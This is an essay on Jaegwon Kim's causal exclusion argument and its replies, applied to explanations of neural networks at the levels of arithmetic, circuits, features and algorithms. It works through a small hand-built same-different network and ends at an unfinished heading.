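# Can explanations of one system at different levels all be true? The exclusion problem and neural networks

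## The terms, and a small network described three ways

An artificial neural network is a program that takes in numbers, multiplies and adds them many times, and puts out other numbers, which people read as a word, a label or a move in a game. Researchers can explain why a network gave a particular output in several ways. They can list the arithmetic step by step. They can identify the connected parts of the network that produced the output, which they call a circuit. They can also describe what the activity inside the network stood for, using what they call features. Researchers move freely between these explanations, but it is less clear whether they are three different explanations or one explanation put three ways, and, if there are three, whether all of them can be true of the same output.

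Philosophers have argued for decades over the same kind of question about brains. Suppose someone waves because she wishes to greet a friend. Her arm also rises because nerve cells sent signals to her muscles, and those signals seem sufficient to raise it, so it is unclear what the wish contributes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* lists this as the problem of exclusion, the worry that brain states take over the causal role of mental states. Jaegwon Kim, the philosopher who pressed it hardest, argued that a complete lower-level explanation excludes a higher-level one unless the two pick out the same thing. His argument and nearly every reply to it depend on a few terms.

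### Levels, realizers and identity

A *level of description* is a vocabulary for describing a system, and some levels leave out detail that others keep. Bubble sort, a procedure for putting a list of numbers in order, is an example. It runs along the list comparing neighbours, swaps any two that are in the wrong order, and repeats until no swaps are needed. *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (Geiger, Potts and Icard, 2023) describes bubble sort at several levels of detail. The most detailed description tracks every comparison and swap. A coarser one gives only the state of the list after each pass, and the coarsest gives only the original list and the sorted one. All of these descriptions can be accurate about the same run.

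Higher-level facts *supervene* on lower-level facts when the higher-level facts cannot differ unless the lower-level facts differ too. Whether a digital photograph shows a face supervenes on its pixels, because a photograph of a face cannot become a photograph of something else unless at least one pixel changes. The dependence runs only one way, since a photograph of a face will usually still show a face after a single pixel changes.

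A *realizer* is the particular lower-level state in virtue of which a higher-level property is present on a given occasion. When a ship's lamp sends the letter S in Morse code, the realizer of that S is three short flashes. Three short radio beeps can also realize an S. This is an example of *multiple realizability*, which means that different lower-level states can realize the same higher-level property.

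*Identity* is the relation a thing has only to itself, whatever names people give it. The usual example in the philosophy of mind is pain and the stimulation of certain nerve tissue, which philosophers call C-fibres. A reductionist holds that the pain is the C-fibre stimulation. On this view, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the two concepts refer to one event, so the pain causes whatever the stimulation causes. To *reduce* something higher-level, in this sense, is to show that it is identical with something lower-level. Property dualists accept that the brain feels pain but deny that the property of being in pain reduces to any physical property. According to the encyclopedia, they also allow that an exact physical duplicate of a person in pain might feel nothing. That means giving up supervenience as well, at least if "cannot differ" has its strictest sense.

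Many philosophers take a position between reductionism and dualism. They hold that pain supervenes on the physical state of the brain but is not identical with it, and their usual reason is multiple realizability. If an octopus can be in pain without having C-fibres, then pain is not the same thing as C-fibre stimulation, however closely the two go together in people. Kim argued against this middle position.

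### Weights, activations, features and circuits

A network consists of units in layers, with connections running from each layer to the next. A *weight* is the number on a connection, and it determines how strongly one unit's value raises or lowers another's. Training normally sets the weights, and they stay fixed afterward. An *activation* is the value a unit has on a particular input. If a unit with an activation of 2 feeds another unit through a weight of −3, it contributes −6.

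The weights and the input determine everything the network computes. Geiger, Potts and Icard find it ironic that a so-called black box is in one sense easy to explain, because anyone who has its parameters knows exactly how each component affects the others. But having the parameters does not give a person any sense of having understood something.

A *feature* is a part or direction of a network's internal activity that researchers take to represent something, and what it represents is its *content*. The activations of many units form a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. A direction in that space is a combination of units in fixed proportions. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require that a feature's activity predict the presence of some concept, and that changing the activity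 change the behaviour that goes with that concept. In one of their examples, researchers can make a language model more or less likely to refuse a request by changing its activity along a single direction.

Single units often make poor features because one unit may respond strongly to several concepts with no obvious connection. Barez and colleagues warn that finding one direction that controls refusal does not show that it is the model's only representation of refusal. The same concept may have several representations, in different layers and of different shapes.

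A *circuit* is a subgraph of a network's computation whose connected parts together produce a behaviour. In a diagram of the whole computation as boxes and arrows, a circuit is some of the boxes and the arrows between them. The best-known example in language models involves two attention heads, components that move information from one position in a text to another. Together, they find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word that came after it.

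Circuits and features overlap, because the boxes of a circuit can be either features or pieces of the architecture, such as attention heads. Barez and colleagues allow both. A circuit made of features has content from the start, while a circuit of attention heads has none until somebody interprets it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats that interpretation as a separate task. Researchers first find the part of the computation responsible for a behaviour and then work out what that part computes. The interpretation is often an algorithm, meaning a series of steps. In the terms of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the nodes and weights form a low-level causal model of the system, and the algorithm is a hypothesis about a high-level one.

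### A network with 36 weights

Large language models have billions of weights, too many to work through on paper. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe a network small enough to check by hand. It is a simplified version of a larger hand-made network, and they chose its weights instead of training it.

The network takes four inputs, which form two pairs, and its output indicates whether the two pairs show the same relation. The right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or both are mismatched, and "no" if only one pair matches. Psychologists have long used tasks of this kind because they call for a judgement about relations between relations. Geiger and colleagues report that humans and chimpanzees can do such tasks, though two-year-olds and chimpanzees need some help from symbols, and that pigeons and other primates have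 not shown that they can. Some researchers argued that neural networks could not generalize properly on these tasks because the tasks need a system built for handling symbols.

The network has four inputs, x1 to x4, each of which is 0 or 1. These numbers can stand for anything that comes in two kinds. For example, x1 and x2 might represent shapes, and x3 and x4 faces that are either smiling or frowning. The inputs feed a row of four hidden units, h1 to h4, which feed a second row, g1 to g4, which feeds the output Y. "Hidden" means only that the units lie between input and output. Each unit after the inputs multiplies the values it receives by the weights on its connections, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with 0. This last step is called ReLU. A Y of 0 means "yes", and anything above 0 means "no".

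The table gives the weights as sums, omitting those that are 0, and the values of every unit on two inputs.

| Unit | Total before ReLU | Value on (1,0,1,1) | Value on (1,0,1,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | x1 − x2 | 1 | 1 |
| h2 | x2 − x1 | 0 | 0 |
| h3 | x3 − x4 | 0 | 1 |
| h4 | x4 − x3 | 0 | 0 |
| g1 | h1 + h2 − h3 − h4 | 1 | 0 |
| g2 | h3 + h4 − h1 − h2 | 0 | 0 |
| g3 | h1 + h2 | 1 | 1 |
| g4 | h3 + h4 | 0 | 1 |
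| Y | g1 + g2 − 0.99 × g3 − 0.99 × g4 | 0.01 ("no") | 0 ("yes") |

On (1,0,1,1) the first pair is mismatched and the second pair matches. The output total is 1 − 0.99, so Y is 0.01 and the answer is "no". Changing the last input to 0 makes both pairs mismatched. Now g1 and g2 are both 0 and the total is −1.98. ReLU turns that into 0, so the answer is "yes".

The two weights in the bottom row must be negative, although at least one copy of the 2025 paper prints them as 0.99. The output formula for the larger network in Geiger, Potts and Icard subtracts both terms, and the small network works only if it does the same. With +0.99, the two runs would end at 1.99 and 1.98, and the network would give a "no" every time both pairs were mismatched.

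### The same run in numbers, parts and steps

The table already contains one explanation of why (1,0,1,1) produced a "no". The inputs and weights had the values listed, and the sums gave a Y of 0.01. Given the rule for reading Y, this explanation is complete, and it even covers why Y was 0.01 and not 0.02. But a reader could check every line and still not know that the task involved sameness.

A description of the parts does better in that respect. Units h1 and h2 together hold the size of the difference between x1 and x2. The difference is in h1 if x1 is larger and in h2 if x2 is larger, and both units are 0 if the inputs match. Units h3 and h4 do the same for x3 and x4. In the next row, g1 and g2 together give the gap between the two differences, while g3 and g4 pass the differences along for the output to subtract. On (1,0,1,1), the network output "no" because h1 and h2 held a difference,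 h3 and h4 held none, and g1 registered the gap.

How much of this belongs in the circuit depends on which inputs one cares about. With inputs of 0 and 1, g3 and g4 aren't needed. Removing them raises Y to 1 wherever it was 0.01 and leaves it at 0 everywhere else, so all sixteen possible inputs still get the right answer. With other numbers the two units are needed. On (2,0,1,0) both pairs are mismatched, by different amounts, and only the subtraction brings Y down to 0. Even the full network fails if one difference is more than 199 times the other, a limit that inputs of 0 and 1 never get near. On (200,0,1,0), for example, it gives 0.01, a wrong "no".

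The pair of hidden units h3 and h4 counts as a feature under Geiger and colleagues' three conditions for saying that something inside a system represents a property. It must carry information about the property, the system must use that information in doing the task, and it must be possible for the representation to be wrong. The two units have equal values exactly when x3 and x4 match, and the output depends on them. They can also be wrong. If we run (1,0,1,1) again but set h3 to 1, the last two inputs still match, but the hidden values are now those of a mismatched pair, and the output flips from "no" to "yes". If x3 and x4 stand for faces, it is natural to say that h3 and h4 together represent whether the two faces have the same expression.

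If x3 and x4 stood for arrows pointing up or down instead, the same two units would represent sameness of direction, though no weight or activation would have changed. So the content of a feature does not supervene on the numbers in the network alone. It may still supervene on those numbers together with the facts about what the inputs stand for, and anyone who claims that features supervene on lower-level facts needs to include both.

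The third description is the algorithm, which compares the first pair, compares the second pair, and then compares the two results. On (1,0,1,1) the first two comparisons give "different" and "same", which disagree, so the answer is "no". On (1,0,1,0) they give "different" and "different", which agree, so the answer is "yes". This description contains no weights, and when Geiger and colleagues match it to the network, nothing in it corresponds to g1, g2, g3 or g4. It would be just as true of three logic gates on a circuit board, or of a child who did the task that way. Whether an algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network is defined formally, in terms of whether changes to one have matching effects in the other.

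A network built by hand to fit an algorithm could be a special case. But *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) found that networks trained on the same task also learn to represent whether each pair matches, though they do so in directions across a whole layer rather than in pairs of units.

### One property, two realizers

The network can have the property *the first pair differs* in two ways. When the first two inputs are 1 and 0, h1 and h2 are (1,0). When the inputs are 0 and 1, h1 and h2 are (0,1). Which of these occurs makes no difference to the rest of the network, because g1 to g4 depend only on the sum of h1 and h2.

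So (1,0) and (0,1) are two realizers of one property, that the first pair differs. The property can't be identical with either one, because it is also present with the other, and it can't be identical with both, because they are different from each other. It still supervenes on the hidden values, because on any ordinary run the first pair can't change from differing to matching unless h1 or h2 changes. An explanation of the "no" on (1,0,1,1) can therefore cite either of two different things, the hidden values (1,0) or the fact that the first pair differs.

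The realizers can also vary between networks. Doubling every weight between the inputs and h1 to h4 makes a mismatched first pair produce (2,0) or (0,2), but the new network uses the same algorithm and gives the same answers to all sixteen inputs.

The argument from two realizers is limited, because the number of realizers a property has depends on the lower level at which we count them. Among the hidden values, *the first pair matches* has only one realizer, (0,0), whether the inputs are both 0 or both 1. Nothing said so far rules out identifying the property with (0,0) within this network. Among the inputs, the property has two realizers, (0,0) and (1,1).

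A reductionist might also look for a better candidate than (1,0) or (0,1). One is the unit g3, which on inputs of 0 and 1 has the value 1 exactly when the first pair differs. It carries the right information but does not have the right effects. If someone switches h1 and h2 from the values of a mismatched pair to those of a matching pair, or back, the output always becomes what the algorithm would give if its first comparison had gone the other way. Switching g3 alone has that result in only one of the four kinds of case, when the first pair matches and the second does not. In the other three, the answer does not change.

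The stronger candidate is the condition that h1 and h2 be unequal. It covers both (1,0) and (0,1), it has the right effects, and it is a statement about numbers like any other. Geiger and colleagues use equality of the two values to match this pair of units to the algorithm. A reductionist can say that *the first pair differs* is identical to this lower-level property. The opponent will answer that the hidden states grouped as "unequal" have nothing in common except that both arise when the first pair differs and both have the same later effects. On this view, the reductionist has only restated the higher-level property in lower-level words. Whether such a list of states counts as a single property matters a good deal in a trained network, where the corresponding condition might run to thousands of cases, even if the dispute can look like one about labels in a network this small.

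## Kim's argument that one explanation excludes the other

It matters whether *the first pair differs* is identical with a condition on h1 and h2, because Kim came to think that a higher-level property causes nothing unless it is identical with a lower-level one. At first, in the late 1980s, he argued about explanations, and he allowed two explanations of the same event as long as one depended on the other. In his books of 1998 and 2005 he argued about causes, and he no longer accepted a higher-level cause that only depended on a lower-level one.

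### Complete and independent explanations

Kim began with a dispute from the 1960s. Norman Malcolm imagined a man climbing a ladder to get his hat off a roof, and asked what would follow if neurologists could explain all the man's movements. Malcolm thought their explanation would conflict with the ordinary one, that the man climbed because he wanted his hat. Alvin Goldman thought both explanations could be true.

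Kim (1990), in *Mecanismo, propósito y exclusión explicativa* (the Spanish version of his 1989 paper *Mechanism, Purpose, and Explanatory Exclusion*), agreed with Goldman that the man's wish and his neurons can both explain the climbing, but only if at least one of the two explanations is incomplete or depends on the other. This follows from his principle of *explanatory exclusion*, which says that no event has more than one explanation that is both complete and independent.

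Kim saw at once, as the philosopher Lee McIntyre points out, that "complete" and "independent" are ambiguous words. Cases make them clearer. Kim allowed five ways for two explanations of one event to be true together:

- Both cite the same cause under different names. A pond froze because the water lost heat, and because its molecules lost energy of motion.
- One cause is distinct from the other but depends on it, for example by supervening on it.
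- Each cites only part of the cause. A car crashed because the road was icy and because the driver was going too fast.
- The causes are links in one chain. A window broke because a ball hit it, and because a child threw the ball.
- The event is overdetermined, as when two bullets strike at once.

Overdetermination is a real exception to the principle, since each bullet provides a complete and independent explanation. In the remaining cases, one of the explanations is either incomplete or not independent.

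Only identity and dependence seem to fit the man on the ladder. His wish can't be a partial cause if the events in his neurons were enough on their own. It also can't come earlier in the causal chain if he has it at the same time as the brain state that realizes it. The wish and the neurons aren't independent causes the way two bullets from two guns are, because he has the wish in virtue of the state of his neurons. In 1989 Kim was content with either identity or dependence.

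Kim's main reason for the principle was simplicity. If a physiological event is enough for the climbing, Kim argued, the climbing would happen whether or not anything else did. Kim therefore called a second complete explanation "excess baggage" (quoted in Moore 2016, *Explanatory exclusion and mental explanation*). But if the wish supervenes on the man's neurons, those neurons cannot be in that state without the wish, so "whether or not" includes a case that could not arise. Kim also observed that anyone with two full explanations of an event will want to know how they are related. That is a good reason to look for a relation, but not yet a reason to reject either explanation.

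### From explanations to causes

People can invent any number of explanations, so something else must limit how many are true. Kim derived that limit from a view he called *explanatory realism*, on which a fire explains some smoke because it stands in an objective relation to the smoke, in this case causation. If the fire had not caused the smoke, the explanation would be wrong, however satisfying. Roski's *In defence of explanatory realism* includes other relations too, such as grounding, in which one fact holds because of another without being caused by it. In a passage that appears in *Kim on Causal Exclusion*, Kim finds explanatory exclusion plausible on every theory of explanation except those opposed to realism, which treat explanations as only useful fictions or instruments.

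Given realism, a limit on causes is also a limit on explanations, because a complete explanation of the climbing has to cite a sufficient cause of it. If the climbing had only one sufficient cause at a given time, two complete explanations must either both cite that cause or cite causes at different points in the same causal chain. Either way, the explanations are not independent.

Gibb argues in *Explanatory Exclusion and Causal Exclusion* that Kim's principle is plausible only if we already have a rule for counting explanations, which would tell us whether two explanations that cite the same cause are two or one. She argues that both ways of defending the rule Kim needs are implausible, and she would replace his principle with a much weaker one.

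Moore counts explanations by their meaning. "He was in pain" does not mean the same as "his C-fibres fired", so a reductionist, who thinks that both report one cause, still has two explanations. Moore then tightens Kim's principle to allow only one complete explanation for each causal relation. He concludes, surprisingly, that the tighter principle is a problem for the reductionist, not their opponent, because the reductionist has only one causal relation to explain. Once the neurological explanation of it is complete, the explanation in terms of pain is unnecessary. Someone who counts explanations by causal relations would reply that the reductionist has only one explanation, stated in two vocabularies.

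The three descriptions of the small network differ in meaning, so by Moore's method they give three explanations of the "no", even if they describe the same thing. If we count by causal relations instead, we can't say how many explanations there are until we know whether the descriptions describe the same thing.

McIntyre reads even Kim's early papers as allowing only one genuine explanation, the reductive one, wherever supervenience holds. Kim's abstract does not go that far, but his later work does. In 1984 he thought a pain counted as a cause of fear if the pain supervened on one brain state, the fear supervened on another, and the first brain state caused the second. By 2005, in a passage that Moore quotes, he called this "an empty verbal ploy", since the first brain state causes the second whether or not we also call the pain a cause.

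### The causal argument in two stages

Kim gave the causal argument in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998) and again in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005). He assumes that a higher-level property causes something and derives a contradiction. Here, "a property causes something" means that the property's presence on a particular occasion causes it. Let M be the pain, M* the fear that follows it, and P and P* the brain states that realize them.

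In the first stage, Kim argues that M can cause M* only by causing P*.

1. M causes M*.
2. M* supervenes on lower-level facts, so it has a realizer, P*.
3. P* is enough for M* to be present, whatever happened before.
4. So M can cause M* only by causing P*.

In the second stage, he argues that M cannot cause P*.

5. M has a realizer too, P, which is present at the same time as M.
6. By causal closure, P* has a sufficient physical cause at that time, and this cause is P.
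7. M is not identical with P.
8. By the exclusion principle, P* has no more than one sufficient cause at that time unless it is overdetermined.
9. Higher-level properties do not systematically overdetermine their effects, so P* is not overdetermined.
10. So M does not cause P*, and therefore does not cause M*.

The conclusion contradicts the assumption that M causes M*. Anyone who wants to keep that assumption has to give up something else.

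Kim argued that if P* is enough for M*, M can cause M* only by causing P*. This step is easy to accept for a photograph, where nothing can change the face except by changing the pixels. Kim named the principle behind it after Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century theologian who held that God creates the whole world anew at every instant, so that nothing exists because of what existed the moment before. Similarly, Kim thought, P* determines whether M* is present, so an earlier event can affect M* only by way of P*.

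Some philosophers reply that mental events cause other mental events while physical events cause physical ones, and that causing M* and realizing M* are different relations that don't compete. On this view, in an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem*, Devin's belief that his gecko has died makes him sad, but only physical events make him cry. Most people who believe in mental causation want to say that the belief causes both. *Mental Causation, Autonomy and Action Theory* criticizes recent versions of this reply by Lei Zhong and Tuomas Pernu.

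In the second stage, closure is the reason to keep P as the cause of P* and drop M. Keeping M and dropping P would violate closure, because a physical event would then have a cause but no sufficient physical cause. Closure alone does not rule out M, since a physical event could have another cause in addition to a sufficient physical one. Some philosophers defend a stronger principle, that physical events have only physical causes, but this assumes most of what Kim set out to prove. The usual evidence for closure is the conservation laws of physics and the success of neuroscience in tracing behaviour to events in the brain.

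As I have stated it, the exclusion principle rules out only a second *sufficient* cause, so M could still be a cause that isn't sufficient. According to the encyclopedia, Kim also had a stricter version, under which an effect with one sufficient cause has no other cause at that time, sufficient or not. The argument needs either this version or the assumption that M, if it is a cause, is a sufficient one.

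Kim once called the exclusion principle "virtually an analytic truth", meaning that it is close to true by definition. Kevin Morris disagrees, in a volume in Kim's memory edited by Horgan and McLaughlin (2022). He cites Steinvör Árnadóttir and Tim Crane's example of a hammer that makes a dent in the soft clay it lies on. Both the hammer's head and the whole hammer cause the dent, yet nobody would compare them to two bullets. Morris would base the principle only on simplicity, on the grounds that, other things being equal, we should prefer a picture of the world with fewer causes. Kim's argument would then no longer be a proof, because simplicity would have to be weighed against other considerations.

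The principle looks stronger if causation is production, as Kim thinks, meaning that a cause brings its effect into existence. If P produces the whole effect, M has nothing left to produce. On other theories, a cause makes a difference to its effect, or the effect follows from it by a law, and it is much less clear why an effect should have only one such cause.

### Which premise each reply denies

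| Reply | What it denies |
|---|---|
| Reductionism | That M is not identical with P |
| Interactionist dualism | Causal closure |
| Epiphenomenalism, on which mental events have causes but no effects | That M causes anything |
| Separate mental and physical causation | That M can cause M* only by causing P* |
| Systematic overdetermination | That such overdetermination does not occur |
| Constitution | The exclusion principle, where P makes up M |
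| Determinable and determinate | The exclusion principle, where P is a specific way of having M |
| Difference-making | That P is the cause that matters, or else the exclusion principle |
| Different questions | That a complete answer to one question leaves no room for an answer to another |

The difference-making reply has two entries because its defenders disagree about the exclusion principle. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some of them keep the principle and use it against Kim. They argue that P is enough for the effect, but the effect would still have occurred with a different realizer of M, so M is the difference-maker and P is not. Critics reply that this abandons closure, because P no longer counts as a cause. Other defenders, who define causes by what happens under interventions, accept both M and P as causes and reject the exclusion principle.

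### Functional reduction or no causal power

Kim did not want to conclude that pains never cause anything. He thought the premise to give up was non-identity, and his method for doing so was *functional reduction*. In a review of *Qualia and Mental Causation in a Physical World*, Stoljar describes the two premises behind this method. The first defines pain by its causal role, as whatever state has certain causes, such as damage to the body, and certain effects, such as wincing. The second, which takes scientific work to establish, is that a particular physical state has those causes and effects. It follows that pain is that physical state and has all its effects.

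Multiple realizability looks like an obstacle because different physical states might fill the role of pain in people and in octopuses. Kim answered that "pain" then picks out different states in each, as "the home team" picks out different teams in different towns. On this view, there is no single property of pain over and above the physical states that fill the role, so multiple realizability doesn't show that pain is a distinct higher-level property. The drawback is that if pain in people and pain in octopuses are different properties, a law about pain in both is really two laws, one for each property.

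The method works only for properties that can be defined by their causal roles. Kim thought that beliefs and desires could be defined this way but that the felt quality of experience, such as the way a pain feels, could not. He accepted that this quality has no causal power. That is why he titled his 2005 book *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*, and why Melnyk, reviewing it, describes Kim's considered view as a rejection of physicalism.

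In *Realism in Mind*, Restrepo Echavarría (2010) discusses Kim's dilemma alongside Alexander's dictum, the principle that we should not believe in things that play no part in the causal structure of the world. Anyone who accepts both has to say that irreducible properties do not exist. Kim accepted that felt qualities exist, so he could not apply the dictum to them.

### The argument run on the small network

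On the input (1,0,1,1), let M be *the first pair differs* and M* be *the answer is "no"*. The hidden values h1 = 1 and h2 = 0 together realize M, and Y = 0.01 realizes M*.

The first stage is easy to accept here, because once Y is 0.01, the answer is "no" whatever came before. So if the difference in the first pair caused the "no", it did so by causing Y to be 0.01.

For the second stage, the hidden values (1,0), together with the weights and the values of h3 and h4, were enough for Y to be 0.01. *The first pair differs* is not identical to (1,0), because it is also present when the values are (0,1). Y's value also did not have two unrelated causes, as a man's death might if two bullets hit him. By the exclusion principle, *the first pair differs* did not cause Y to be 0.01, and so did not cause the "no". Neither M nor (1,0) is sufficient on its own, but the comparison is fair because both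 require the same contribution from the rest of the network.

The way the network runs takes the place of physical closure. Geiger and colleagues treat the network as a causal model that can be solved by starting with the inputs and computing each later value from earlier ones. The earlier activations and the weights fix the output, and no step of the calculation refers to sameness or difference. The inputs (1,0,1,1), the first hidden row (1,0,0,0) and the second hidden row (1,0,1,0) were each enough for Y to be 0.01, but they don't exclude each other because they are successive steps in one causal chain. *The first pair differs* can't avoid exclusion in this way, because it is present at the same time as its realizer.

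This replacement is more secure than physical closure in one respect. Evidence could overturn physical closure, whereas the network's rules define how every activation is computed, so the interactionist dualist's reply has no counterpart here. The guarantee holds only while nobody interferes with the network. If a researcher sets h3 to 1 by hand, the inputs and weights no longer fix h3. The principle also needs a small adjustment to allow for chance. When a language model picks its next word at random, as it often does, the activations and weights fix only the probability of each word. Philosophers make the same adjustment to physical closure in case the basic laws of physics involve chance.

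But a chip holds activations as voltages, so the same argument could be used to assign causal power to voltages instead of activations. This raises the worry that causal power drains to the lowest level.

Thinking of causation as production makes exclusion tempting, as the sum for Y shows. On this run the sum is 1 − 0.99. The 1 comes from g1 and the 0.99 from g3, so no term is left for *the first pair differs* to contribute. A nonreductive physicalist can accept this, because she thinks the first pair's difference is present in virtue of the values of h1 and h2, not that it contributes something extra. The arithmetic doesn't show that the difference has no effect unless we also assume the exclusion principle.

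Kim would save the explanation by functional reduction. We define *the first pair differs* as whatever hidden state arises when x1 and x2 are unequal and leads to a "no" if the second pair matches. On the input (1,0,1,1) that state is (1,0), and on (0,1,1,1) it is (0,1). The explanation that the network answered "no" because the first pair differs is then true, and the cause it refers to is the same as in the numerical explanation.

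Four of the sixteen inputs have a mismatched first pair and a matching second pair. Two of them set (h1, h2) to (1,0) and two set it to (0,1), and Y is 0.01, a "no", on all four. Kim can name the cause of each "no", but he can name a single cause for all four only if he accepts h1 and h2 being unequal as a property in its own right.

The causal relevance of content is harder to defend. Swapping the faces for arrows changes what h3 and h4 represent but doesn't change any activation, so we can't distinguish the two contents by their causal role inside the network. We could distinguish them by a wider role that included the source of the inputs, but the parts of that role outside the network affect Y only through the values they give x3 and x4. So someone could accept that *the first pair differs* helped to cause the "no" and still doubt that what the hidden units represent had any effect on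 it.

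## Overdetermination, and whether causal power drains to the lowest level

Kim's exclusion principle makes an exception for overdetermined effects, but hardly anyone thinks our actions are overdetermined the way a man's death is when two bullets hit him at once. People act on their wishes hundreds of times a day, and it would be incredible if a second, unrelated cause in the brain arrived at the right moment every time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the massive coincidence argument. But a wish is related to the neurons that realize it, so Kim's argument depends partly on whether two causes can both be sufficient without being independent, as the bullets are. It is also unclear where the argument stops, because if neurons take over the causal role of wishes, molecules might take over the causal role of neurons.

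### Bennett's test

Karen Bennett (2003), in *Why the Exclusion Problem Seems Intractable*, proposed a test for overdetermination, which she later defended in *Exclusion Again*. Take two causes, m and p, and an effect, e. According to Bennett, m and p overdetermine e only if both of these conditionals are true, and neither is true vacuously:

- If m had happened without p, e would still have happened.
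- If p had happened without m, e would still have happened.

A conditional is vacuously true if its first half describes something impossible, as in "if this triangle had four sides, it would be blue". For m and p to overdetermine e, they must pass the test, and each must also be a sufficient cause of e.

| m and p | e | e if m without p? | e if p without m? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bullets that hit at once | A man dies | Yes | Yes |
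| A bullet that hits and one that misses | A man dies | Yes | No |
| Ice on the road and the driver's speed | A car crashes | No | No |
| A pond's loss of heat and its molecules' loss of energy | The pond freezes | Impossible case | Impossible case |
| *The first pair differs* and the hidden values (1,0) | The network's "no" | Yes | Impossible case |

In the last row, *the first pair differs* means that h1 and h2 register a difference. If they had registered one without having the values (1,0), they would have had the values (0,1), and the answer would still have been "no". The second conditional is vacuous because h1 and h2 can't have the values (1,0) without registering a difference. A researcher could set the hidden units to (1,0) by hand while the inputs x1 and x2 matched. That would separate the hidden values from a difference between the inputs, but the inputs don't compete with the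 hidden values because they come earlier in the same causal chain.

Kim's own argument against overdetermination concerns the first conditional. If the physical cause of an action had been absent, Kim argued, a sufficient mental cause would still have produced a physical event, but that event would have had no physical cause, and closure would fail. Ned Block replies in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?* (2003) that Kim has imagined the wrong case. If Cain and Abel had eaten different food for the ten years before Cain strangled Abel, their bodies would have contained different molecules, but the strangling would still have killed Abel. When one realizer is missing, another may well take its place, as (0,1) can take the place of (1,0), and then closure holds.

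The second conditional is harder to assess for people than for the network, because C-fibres can fire without pain, for example in a dish. Bennett's answer depends on what makes a cause sufficient. On a strict view, only the C-fibres together with everything relevant around them are sufficient to pull a hand off a stove. Physicalists think this larger state guarantees the pain, which makes the conditional vacuous. On a looser view, the C-fibres only need to be sufficient in the circumstances. The conditional is then false, because C-fibres that fired without pain would have to be in different circumstances, such as the dish, where they wouldn't move a hand.

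The looser version assumes, not always correctly, that whatever makes the firing amount to pain is also needed for the movement. A spinal reflex can pull a hand off a hot stove before the person feels any pain, so the nerves would have moved the hand with or without the pain. This isn't a counterexample to Bennett, because the pain comes too late to cause the movement. A counterexample would need a pain that did cause the movement and nerve activity that would have caused it even without the pain.

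Property dualists cannot use Bennett's answer. If only a law of nature connects C-fibres with pain, the smallest change that would remove the pain is to break that law and leave everything physical as it was. Given closure, the hand would still move, so the second conditional is true and not vacuous. Dualists also think the pain could have occurred without the C-fibres, and if the pain was a sufficient cause, it would still have moved the hand. So on their view the pain and the C-fibres overdetermine the movement, as two bullets can overdetermine a death.

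None of this shows that pains cause anything. Bennett compares the exclusion problem to a lack of job openings, which can keep people out of work even if nothing is wrong with their skills. If her test is right, a sufficient physical cause doesn't fill the only opening, but pains may still lack the skills for the job. Kim agreed that a pain and its realizer are not independent, but he thought this dependence created the problem, because a cause that depends on another is threatened by the one it depends on.

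### When one cause depends on the other

Steinvör Árnadóttir, in *Overdetermination and Elimination*, calls this second kind of case *weak* overdetermination. The causes are distinct and both sufficient, and neither leads to the other, but they are not independent. Kim counts only independent causes as genuine overdetermination, so his exclusion principle rules out the weak kind completely. Árnadóttir finds the same assumption in Trenton Merricks's argument that there are no baseballs. Merricks holds that atoms arranged in the way we associate with a baseball are enough to shatter a window. A baseball distinct from those atoms would be causally redundant, so he concludes that there isn't one. Árnadóttir thinks that anyone who finds Kim's argument compelling should also accept that this one is.

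In 2003 the philosopher Theodore Sider asked what is supposed to be wrong with weak overdetermination. It involves no obvious contradiction, and it doesn't require a coincidence, since the close relation between a baseball and its atoms explains why both are there. The best answer is probably that it posits more causes than we have evidence for. Merricks argues that if we have evidence that one bullet killed a man and no evidence of another, we shouldn't suppose there were two. The atoms likewise account for everything the baseball seems to do, including how it looks to us.

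Árnadóttir replies that we can remove the second bullet from the story and keep the first, but we can't remove the baseball and keep the atoms arranged exactly as they are. She also doubts that Merricks's theory is simpler, because he has to say which arrangements of atoms he means and may not be able to do so without mentioning baseballs. The strength of this last point depends on the case. In the small network, we can pick out the relevant hidden states by adding two numbers, so a reductionist does get a simpler theory. In a brain or a large network, there may be no known way to pick out the relevant states except by what they represent or what they do.

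According to Árnadóttir, both arguments depend on the principle that a second sufficient cause must have causal powers the first lacks, but neither Kim nor Merricks defends it. She suspects that people accept it because they confuse it with Alexander's dictum, which requires a thing to have causal powers but not extra ones. David Lewis similarly argued that a plastic dishpan can't be distinct from the plastic in it, because the two together would then weigh twice as much. But people who think they are distinct also think they share all their matter, so they have no reason to expect extra weight. Árnadóttir says that, for the same reason, we shouldn't expect a baseball to have more power than its atoms to break a window on any one occasion.

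In 1998 Kim asked why we should think there are two events if the pain has the same causal powers as its realizer. This question is his best answer to Árnadóttir. She replies that the pain and its realizer differ across occasions, because pains follow patterns that no neat physical property follows. Kim could accept this and still say that there was only one cause each time. So for a single "no" from the small network, they may disagree about little more than how to count causes. Their disagreement matters more for the four inputs that share a mismatched first pair and a matching second pair. Árnadóttir can cite that mismatch as a cause of all four answers, whereas Kim first needs a general property of the hidden units.

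Árnadóttir also denies that the exclusion principle follows if causation is production. If someone throws a clay statue through a window, the push the statue gives the glass is the same push the clay gives it, so both can produce the break without a second push. Bennett agrees that the dispute doesn't depend on which theory of causation is right. She argues that philosophers who replace production with mere dependence still have to explain why a pain and its realizer don't overdetermine their effects the way two bullets can overdetermine a death.

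Sara Bernstein divides defenders of such causes into those who deny that there is any overdetermination and those who accept it. Russo (2013), in *A Defense of Nonreductive Mental Causation*, accepts it and argues that it is harmless. Bennett denies it, but she thinks the wording doesn't matter as long as everyone agrees that the case differs from a firing squad.

### Redundant parts in a language model

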